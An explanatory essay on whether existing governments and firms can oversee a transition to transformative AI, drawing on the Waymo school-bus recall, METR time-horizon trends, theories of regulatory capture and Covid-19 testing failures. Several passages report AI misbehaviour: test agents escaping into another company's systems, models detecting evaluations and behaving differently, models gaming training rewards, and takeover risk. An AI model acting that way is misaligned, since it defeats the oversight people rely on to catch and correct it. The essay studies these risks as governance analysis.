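# Can existing governments and firms manage a transition to transformative AI?

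## What it would mean to manage an AI transition

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The transition would be the period when those effects arrive while people still live under laws, ministries and companies that developed when change was slower. Managing it would mean roughly what managing medicines or banks means today, which is that someone notices when something is going wrong and someone with the power to fix it does so before the damage is done. People disagree sharply about whether existing governments and firms can do this, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the word "control" for several different things.

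Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. The short definition is AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI can meet a longer definition in any of three ways. AI systems could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind some world-changing technology. They could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could also drive the change itself. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that can match people at any intellectual task, so AI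 that excelled in a few fields but was useless in the rest could still be transformative.

Readers can easily underestimate the comparison with the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that they kept taking it to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", and to correct them he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four versions of the definition and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what would count as "comparable". Nobody will therefore be able to announce the day transformative AI arrives, so institutions cannot wait for that day before they prepare.

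The best short account of where AI stands in December 2026 comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July, states that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. It also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing roughly three- to eightfold each year. Economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution have not appeared, and the Panel could not yet tell whether gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.

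### Three things people call control

Institutional control is the ability of identifiable people and bodies to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or reverse it in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the source of this idea, adds that they must answer for failing to use their power. Under this definition, a person who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control.

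Technical control is a separate question of whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Alignment is different again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these might be the developer's, the users' or society's.

Suppose a driverless taxi passes a school bus that has stopped to let children on. If the company built the taxi to put saving time ahead of obeying traffic law, the fault resembles an alignment failure. If nobody can halt the taxi, technical control is missing. If the company could halt it, but nobody who sees the danger has the authority to do so, the failure is institutional.

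A society could do well on one of these and badly on another. An AI system that does what its developer wants can do great damage if the developer wants the wrong thing, while a badly aligned system may do little harm if someone spots the trouble early and switches it off. Institutional control still depends on technical control, because an order to shut down a system is useless if nobody can carry it out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into another company's live systems.

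### The feedback loop

Control of any kind works through a feedback loop, in which a controller observes a system, compares it with what was intended, acts on the difference and observes again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby in the 1940s and 1950s to the improvement cycles of factory managers and the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the military theorist John Boyd. The paper's example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off and reads the temperature again.

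They divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. For institutions a finer division into five steps is more useful, because different people usually carry them out:

1. Observe: someone records what the system is doing.
2. Judge: someone works out what the record means and how serious it is.
3. Decide: someone with authority chooses a response.
4. Act: the response reaches the system itself.
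5. Learn: someone checks whether the response worked and changes the design or the rule if it did not.

One real case is a fairly ordinary product recall involving driverless taxis and school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, driving around a school bus. On 17 October the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the regulator was responding to a media report of such an incident. The defect it had to judge was that the cars would slow or stop for a bus, as they should, and then sometimes drive on.

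Waymo finished installing new software across its fleet in November. On 5 December it announced a voluntary recall, which formally declared a software fix that the cars already had. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked it to keep away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the district had also counted five incidents in November after an earlier software update.

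It happened again on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers were not reliable either.

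The last step came late, on 9 November 2026, when NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A failure at any step could have undone the others, and several nearly did. Without the video, the regulator would have had nothing to judge. On 12 January the observing was fine, since the car had stopped and the bus had cameras, but one wrong judgement in Michigan meant that every later step efficiently carried out a mistake. The Austin district observed the problem and judged it correctly, but it had no authority to decide, and Waymo refused its request. Acting was the easy part here because one company could rewrite the software of every car, whereas an ordinary car stays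 on the road with its fault if the owner throws away the recall letter. Even after a recall, somebody has to count the incidents again to find out whether it worked.

The response delay is the time between the first sign of a problem and effective action on it. For the school buses, it had reached about fourteen months by November 2026, and it was still unclear whether the action had been effective. That delay is tolerable for a defect that one company can patch, but over the same period, at the rate the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would have grown by a factor of between four and eleven.

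A control loop can fail because of delay even when every step works. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature only once a year. Even if its readings were perfectly accurate, the room would still freeze. They use a heater too weak for a blizzard to illustrate Ashby's "law of requisite variety", the principle that a controller needs responses to match the range of disturbances it may meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this to AI companies and their overseers. If AI systems change faster than the people in charge can understand and respond, those people may keep their formal authority but lose control in practice.

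### Who can perform which step

The institutions that would have to run this loop for AI already exist. They include frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and public institutions such as legislatures, regulators, government testing bodies, courts and international bodies. The powers of these public institutions vary widely.

| Institution | Steps it can perform on frontier AI today | Main limits |
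|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and their boards | All five, for their own models | No power over rivals; a commercial interest in going ahead |
| Legislatures | Decide, for everyone under their laws | Slow; rely on others to observe |
| Regulators | Observe, judge, decide and act where a law covers the matter | Gaps in the law; small staffs |
| Government testing bodies | Observe and judge | Limited access; no general power to stop a release |
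| Courts | Judge, decide and order a remedy | Must wait for someone to bring a case |
| International bodies | Observe, judge and discuss | Cannot give orders to a developer |

What a regulator can do depends heavily on the authority a legislature has already given it. NHTSA could open an inquiry within weeks because American law had long given it authority over unsafe cars. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI models. The European Union's AI Act provides for oversight, but the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill to require safety tests, drafted in April 2026, had not advanced five months later.

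The testing bodies are the newest of these institutions, and their remits differ. South Korea's institute includes loss of control over AI in its mandate, while the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). How much they can examine also depends on the time a company gives them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of an OpenAI model in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final version.

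International bodies are even weaker. According to the United Nations, its scientific panel writes assessments and governments discuss them at a Global Dialogue. Neither body's mandate covers military AI. The Panel calls each existing forum, from the AI summits to the standards committees, "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

So only the developer can take a problem through the whole loop alone. Everyone else has to go through several organisations, and each handover takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that different bodies hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Dividing these powers can be reasonable, since few people would want a company to be the only judge of its own product, and the school-bus defect came to light because a television station and a school district were watching from outside. But a warning from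 one body needs to oblige another to act, and for frontier AI it often does not.

### What counts as success

People who argue about whether institutions will "cope" with AI are often answering different questions.

Institutions managing an AI transition will not prevent every harm, and nobody holds them to that standard in other fields. People die on the roads in every country that regulates cars. An AI accident that an agency failed to prevent is therefore weak evidence that the agency has failed at its job, unless the same accident keeps happening.

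Another question is whether governments and firms will avoid irreversible harm. A feedback loop is less useful here because learning from the first mistake comes too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a decision that cannot be undone can be controlled only before the point of no return. A common example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once anyone can download them, the developer cannot take them back. In the most extreme scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The plausibility of these scenarios is contested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found "weak plausibility" for most of the components of such a scenario, and concluded that governance cannot rest on estimates of probability alone.

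The main question is whether institutions will remain able to correct course. This overlaps with the question of irreversible harm, because managing the transition includes preventing disasters that would destroy the institutions that should respond to them. But institutions can also lose the ability to correct course without a disaster. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a society that comes to rely so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control weakens. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can make people lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI system gaining control of it. They also treat control as a matter of degree and level. A company might lose control of one model while the country around it can still notice and respond. A democracy might avoid any major accident and still lose that ability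 if its elections were too infrequent or it couldn't remove a dangerous leader between them.

The ability to correct course is also easier to study than the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, because estimating that chance means forecasting machines that do not exist yet. A government's or company's past conduct can help show whether it can hear bad news, act on it and check the result.

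## The argument that governments and firms will fail

The case that today's governments and companies will fail to manage transformative AI has no single author. Economists, sociologists and AI researchers supplied its parts over about fifty years, mostly while writing about other things, and people who make the argument today tend to lean on one or two parts and leave the rest unspoken. Put together, it has five premises:

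1. AI changes faster than institutions respond.
2. The overseen know more than the overseers.
3. Those who could act bear the cost of acting, through competition, regulatory capture or national rivalry.
4. Institutions learn mainly after disasters, and this one may allow no second attempt.
5. Oversight bodies often exist in form while people ignore them in practice.

The conclusion is that existing governments and firms will lose the ability to notice, judge and correct serious AI problems in time. Each premise is clearly true of some institutions sometimes, but the conclusion requires much more than that.

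### AI changes faster than institutions respond

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the "Collingridge dilemma". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The "pacing problem" is a broader term for law falling behind technology. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies both ideas to robots and divides the delay into three measurable periods: the time until the effects become reliably visible, until an institution responds, and until support reaches the workers or regions affected. Liu counts a delay as ending with a new legal duty, a formal review or money that actually arrives, but not with speeches or consultations.

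Delay matters so much because growth compounds while a response is being prepared. If a quantity doubles every T months and the response takes D months, the quantity will have grown by a factor of 2^(D/T) when the response arrives. If a new law takes two years (D = 24), something that doubles every seven months will be about 11 times as large by then, and something that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large.

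People usually represent AI in this formula with the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January recalculation on a larger set of tasks, gives the same long-run figure, but doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

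| Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month delay | Growth during a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | nearly 300 times |

Growth is exponential in the length of the delay, so halving the delay reduces the growth factor to its square root. With a four-month doubling time, a government that responds in one year instead of two faces an 8-fold increase instead of a 64-fold one. Small errors in the doubling time also change the result a lot, because it too is in the exponent. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but varying a four-month doubling time by 10% either way still puts two-year growth anywhere from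 44-fold to 102-fold.

This does not mean that AI becomes 64 times more dangerous in two years. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that AI agents do worse on messier work. Equal proportional increases in task length also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

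Danger also depends on what the task is, who has the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the likely victims defend themselves. Suppose that breaking into a certain hospital's records would take an expert 16 hours. A model with a horizon of half an hour would almost always fail, and doubling that to an hour would change little for the hospital. Four more doublings would bring the horizon to 16 hours and give the model a roughly even chance of success. Further growth would push the odds towards certainty, after which it would add almost nothing to this risk. Meanwhile, the hospital might have used the same model to find and fix the vulnerability. This kind of danger rises in steps, so a two-year delay can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a step occurs during it, and regulators do not know in advance when the steps will occur.

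The best objection is that institutions only have to keep up with how people use AI, not with everything it can do, and use spreads slowly. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about forty years after the first central power stations to get much extra output from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and work around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be slowed in a similar way, limited more by human and organisational change than by capability. They are probably right about schools, hospitals and most jobs, but some harms don't require wide adoption. One criminal group with a capable model is enough for a cyberattack, and the OpenAI agents that got into another company's systems in July 2026 were still being tested.

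### Whether AI progress is speeding up

The formula treats the doubling time as fixed. If AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, the doubling time could shrink while legislatures keep their usual pace. The 2026 evidence on this is confusing.

Some evidence points to a sharp acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI published a measure of how badly 13 of its models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this measure had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the gain may not carry over to other work. METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated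 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic's overall progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecaster Tom Davidson is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then become self-reinforcing, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

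Google DeepMind reached a different result in October 2026. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Something may have changed within weeks, or the index may not capture the effect. An executive in an interview may also use the term more loosely than it would be used in a technical report backed by figures.

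Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the acceleration on other grounds. Extrapolating from benchmarks put the time horizon of the best models in September 2026 at 26.7 hours with an 80% success rate, but data on real work implied a horizon closer to 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which might be ahead of both. The comparison also requires translating one benchmark into another, though it is hard to attribute a gap of more than a hundredfold to that translation.

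METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells MIT Technology Review's account, reports continued exponential gains on some tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The pessimists' argument can still hold, since even at the old doubling time of seven months, time horizons grow elevenfold in two years. The argument becomes much weaker only if time horizons turn out to have little to do with what AI does in practice.

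### The overseen know more than the overseers

Economists developed principal-agent theory largely in the 1970s. A principal, such as a shareholder or a government, relies on an agent whose effort and knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. The agent can cut corners or slant its reports, so the principal has to spend money on monitoring or find rewards and penalties that bring the agent's interests closer to its own. A frontier AI developer is an agent of the public in this sense. Unusually for a product, an AI model may be one too, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

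*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from the tools that American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing tools use simple statistics protected as trade secrets, so a court could fix their opacity by ordering disclosure. But when a model adapts to its evaluators, even full access to its weights and training records is not enough to establish how it will behave outside evaluations.

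Ordinary secrecy also remains a problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this mainly to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust METR that the evidence supports them.

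On the other hand, governments regularly oversee people who know more than they do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not invent most of the products it reviews. It requires the manufacturer, which knows the product better, to produce the evidence, and withholds permission until that evidence is good enough. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, and Rost rates its accountability as "strong", the top mark on a four-point scale.

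This works because the FDA has tests it can trust and the power to refuse approval. Oversight of frontier AI often lacks both, and more knowledgeable staff would only partly make up for the lack of reliable tests. But it is hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from the AI itself and how much from immature institutions. The most capable systems in Rost's sample also have the newest and most voluntary forms of oversight, and Rost, who made all the ratings alone, concedes that six cases cannot separate the two explanations. If immature institutions are the main problem, better ones could help a good deal.

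### Those who could act bear the cost of acting

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) attributed it to unequal stakes. A rule may be worth millions of dollars to each company in an industry but only a few dollars to each voter, so the companies hire lobbyists and the voters do not notice. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

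Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that a system can stay in a bad state that nearly everyone inside it dislikes if nobody gains by being the first to change. For example, scientists may resent a prestigious journal's fees but still submit papers to it because hiring committees look for publications in it. The committees do this because good scientists submit there.

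A frontier developer that delays a model bears the losses from the delay alone, while everyone shares the added safety. Countries have a similar problem. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre predicts that people will answer any proposal to slow down by saying that China, or the United States, will rush ahead. Developers could promise one another to hold back, but whether that would solve their problem depends largely on who would enforce the promise.

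Even without lobbying, governments and firms can each leave the problem to the other. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, recounts visits to Washington in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*. Policymakers there often assumed that the companies had their AI under control, while people in the industry expected regulation to fix the problem. This is anecdotal evidence from committed advocates, but the failure it describes requires no bad faith, because each side has a reason to wait if it trusts the other to handle the problem.

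Stigler's theory does not easily explain the cases in which industry lost. The US Congress deregulated air travel in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, which a federal board had protected from new competitors. Some companies also want strict rules, either because they already meet them or because they fear that a careless rival will ruin the market for everybody. So the incentives can be overcome, but it may take a long time. The board had protected the airlines for about forty years.

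### Institutions learn mainly after disasters

In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress tightened the law again. Much safety law was likewise passed after a disaster. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why this pattern might be fatal with AI. Researchers normally make progress by failing and trying again, but if a badly aligned system is capable enough to kill everyone, they have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

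Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer's data were inadequate, and the United States escaped most of the harm. The FDA could refuse approval because of the 1938 law, passed after a different disaster more than twenty years earlier. Governments have also acted early without a previous disaster to learn from. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and before any large wave of skin cancer.

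The reply is that the ozone hole was visible and remained so while people negotiated, and that the chemical companies could develop substitutes. An AI system that behaves well under testing and badly afterwards would give less warning, and AI companies have no substitute for frontier AI to sell. But the word "may" in the premise matters, because the chance of a second attempt depends on the kind of harm. Extinction would rule one out, while mass unemployment or a run of cyberattacks would be terrible but leave legislatures able to pass laws. The premise is therefore strong for sudden, irreversible harm and rather weak for most of the other things people worry about.

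### Oversight in form only

The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A company without a safety department looks irresponsible, so it creates one. If the department's demands would interfere with the work, managers prevent it from affecting the work, and it continues to produce documents that please inspectors. In later work on American schools, they found that administrators carefully checked teachers' certificates and pupils' attendance but rarely inspected the teaching.

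An AI developer can have a safety framework, a board committee and an outside evaluator, none of which has ever delayed a product. That record is ambiguous, because a committee that never blocks anything may have no influence, or staff may send it only projects they expect it to pass, in which case it is doing its job. Outsiders would need the company's internal history to tell which is true, and few can see it.

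People also sometimes make real use of structures created for show. METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Because of this apparent formality, the public knows that most of the best evidence is missing. But a disclosure cannot stop anything unless someone with authority reads it and cares, and Meyer and Rowan argued that everybody may be content not to look.

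### From "often fail" to "will fail here"

Even if all five premises are broadly true, it does not follow that institutions will fail with AI, because a society usually has more than one safeguard. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past the developer's safety team and board, an outside evaluator, a regulator and a court, and each of them fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together only one time in 32, or about 3%.

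If a single cause lies behind every failure, the five safeguards all fail together half the time, and having five is no better than having one. The truth is presumably somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause. If a common cause disables all five on one occasion in five, and other failures are independent, with each safeguard still failing half the time overall, they all fail together about 21% of the time. Almost all of that comes from the common cause, so removing it would help far more than adding a sixth safeguard, which would barely change the figure.

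Several features of AI could cause many institutions to fail together. Competition between developers and between countries puts pressure on safety teams, boards and regulators at the same time. Outside evaluators and governments both depend on information from the developer, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead all three. The most serious form of the pessimistic argument is therefore that institutions share weaknesses, and even a long list of separate failures does not establish that.

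Two other calculations support the pessimists. A feedback loop works only if every step does, whereas a set of backup safeguards works if any one of them does. If observing, judging, deciding, acting and learning each work 90% of the time, the whole loop works only 59% of the time. Repetition also increases the risk, since a 3% chance of failure, tolerable once, becomes a 46% chance of at least one failure over twenty separate occasions.

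Famous disasters are a poor guide to how often governments and firms fail. If regulators receive 1,000 warnings, act on 950 and ignore 50, five of which end in disaster, someone who studies only the five disasters will find an ignored warning every time. They may conclude that regulators ignore warnings, even though these regulators acted on 95% of them. Inquiries and books rarely cover prevented disasters. Any judgment based on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, must also consider aviation's long record of safe flights. The historical record can also understate danger, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence about the risk of such a catastrophe.

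### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to quantify the risks from AI. Experts gave their estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those within their expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once for a world that goes on as before and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

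The experts estimated that, with business as usual, governance failure and competitive dynamics each had a 14–17% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. For competitive dynamics, the estimate was 16.6%, which pragmatic efforts would reduce to about 7%. Governance could fail quite often without causing a catastrophe, so these figures don't measure how likely it is to fail.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. The threshold is also fairly low for judging whether institutions will fail, since governments can keep working after an economy loses $100 billion. Two findings are still useful. The experts put most responsibility on developers and on governments and regulators, and Saeri and colleagues see a risk that these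 two groups will weaken together rather than make up for each other's failures, because companies under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules. But the drop from 16.6% to 7% also means that the participants did not regard the outcome as fixed, which suggests they did not think institutions were bound to fail.

### Where the disagreement lies

Aguirre is among the most pessimistic writers on this question. For any danger from AI, Aguirre suggests asking whether advanced AI makes it possible, whether anybody would benefit from causing it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it, and finds the answers are "yes, yes, no" worryingly often. Aguirre expects institutions to fail mainly because the changes are coming too fast, and allows that humanity might adapt to many of them with much more time. Despite the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky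 and Soares of MIRI think the right government intervention could still avert a catastrophe if it came soon enough, though in August 2025 they saw nothing close to a serious response.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Christiano's reason was that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the scoring. The timeline matters for institutions because, if a law takes two years to pass, three years leave time for only one law and almost no time to correct its mistakes.

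Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They see AI as a tool and expect its risks to resemble those of earlier technologies. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb failures and recover, over drastic attempts to keep AI in few hands.

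Their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani places this view on a chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks in its way. Many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics score high on the first and low on the second, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Defenders of existing professions and rules score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people work in the "missing quadrant", which is high on both.

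Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. If AI designs new drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They call existing institutions a source of stability but also call for serious reform, which puts them closer to the pessimists than either side tends to admit. The two sides disagree mostly about how long transformation will take. Legislatures and companies can make mistakes and learn from them if it takes decades, but mostly cannot if it takes three years. Kapoor and colleagues rest part of their case on a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones such as original research. They report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. That evidence could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

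A more hopeful view is that institutions look slow because nothing has yet forced them to hurry. Writers at MIRI attribute a version of this to Google's chief executive, who considers the underlying risk high but expects humanity to be more likely to rally as it rises. They find this outrageous from someone who is helping to create the risk, but the claim could still be true. In an emergency, governments skip consultations and spend money they had said they did not have, and a shorter delay helps a great deal under the formula. But an emergency speeds up decisions only after the people in charge recognise it, not while the danger is growing unseen. It may also make a hasty and mistaken decision more likely. Covid-19 tested both how institutions act before they recognise an emergency and how they act afterwards.

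## Covid-19 as a test of governments under fast change

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, considered what the first months of Covid-19 implied for a "slow takeoff" of AI. Paul Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find this prospect reassuring because governments could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious. Krakovna argued that governments had equivalent chances with Covid-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, a related virus, but did not adapt its lessons to a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but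 most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. People were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu" in March. Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

Writers on AI are drawn to the pandemic because infections grew exponentially, experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, and the harm from delay could be counted. One commenter on Krakovna's post argued that institutions may well try terrible policies but can also notice and fix them. Most governments had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for AI if the warning came years ahead. Another commenter objected that governments had failed at simple, familiar tasks, and the first conceded this.

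### The American test kits

The failure of American testing in February 2020 is a good case for judging that exchange, because officials noticed their mistakes and fixed them. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the virus's genome, which laboratories needed to design a test, was published on 12 January, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began sending test kits to state laboratories on 5 February. A final quality check on 6 February suggested that the kit could fail 33% of the time. NPR, which obtained an unreleased CDC review, reported that officials knew this and sent the kits out anyway.

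Within days, state laboratories were getting positive results from samples that contained no virus. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, a later study by CDC investigators, concluded that one component was contaminated and another had a design flaw. The FDA sent an official, Timothy Stenzel, to find the problem. He found that nobody was in charge of the whole manufacturing process and that staff were assembling kits in the same room as coronavirus material, according to The Scientist's *CDC Lab Contamination Delayed Coronavirus Testing*.

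One faulty kit might not have mattered much, since American hospital and university laboratories often make their own tests. But on 4 February 2020 the health secretary had declared an emergency so that the FDA could authorise new tests quickly, and FDA policy then required laboratories to get that authorisation for their own tests too. The requirement slowed testing and left the country that month with a single authorised test and no backup. POGO, a watchdog group, had reviewed the responses to the 2009 flu pandemic and the Zika outbreak and found that laboratories' own tests made up for slow official ones in both.

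The FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests on 29 February. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the CDC had a working kit at about the same time, within two months of the genome's publication. Correcting a bad rule in 25 days is fast by the standards of most government work, but an epidemic that doubles every four days grows 76-fold in that time, and one that doubles every three days grows more than 300-fold.

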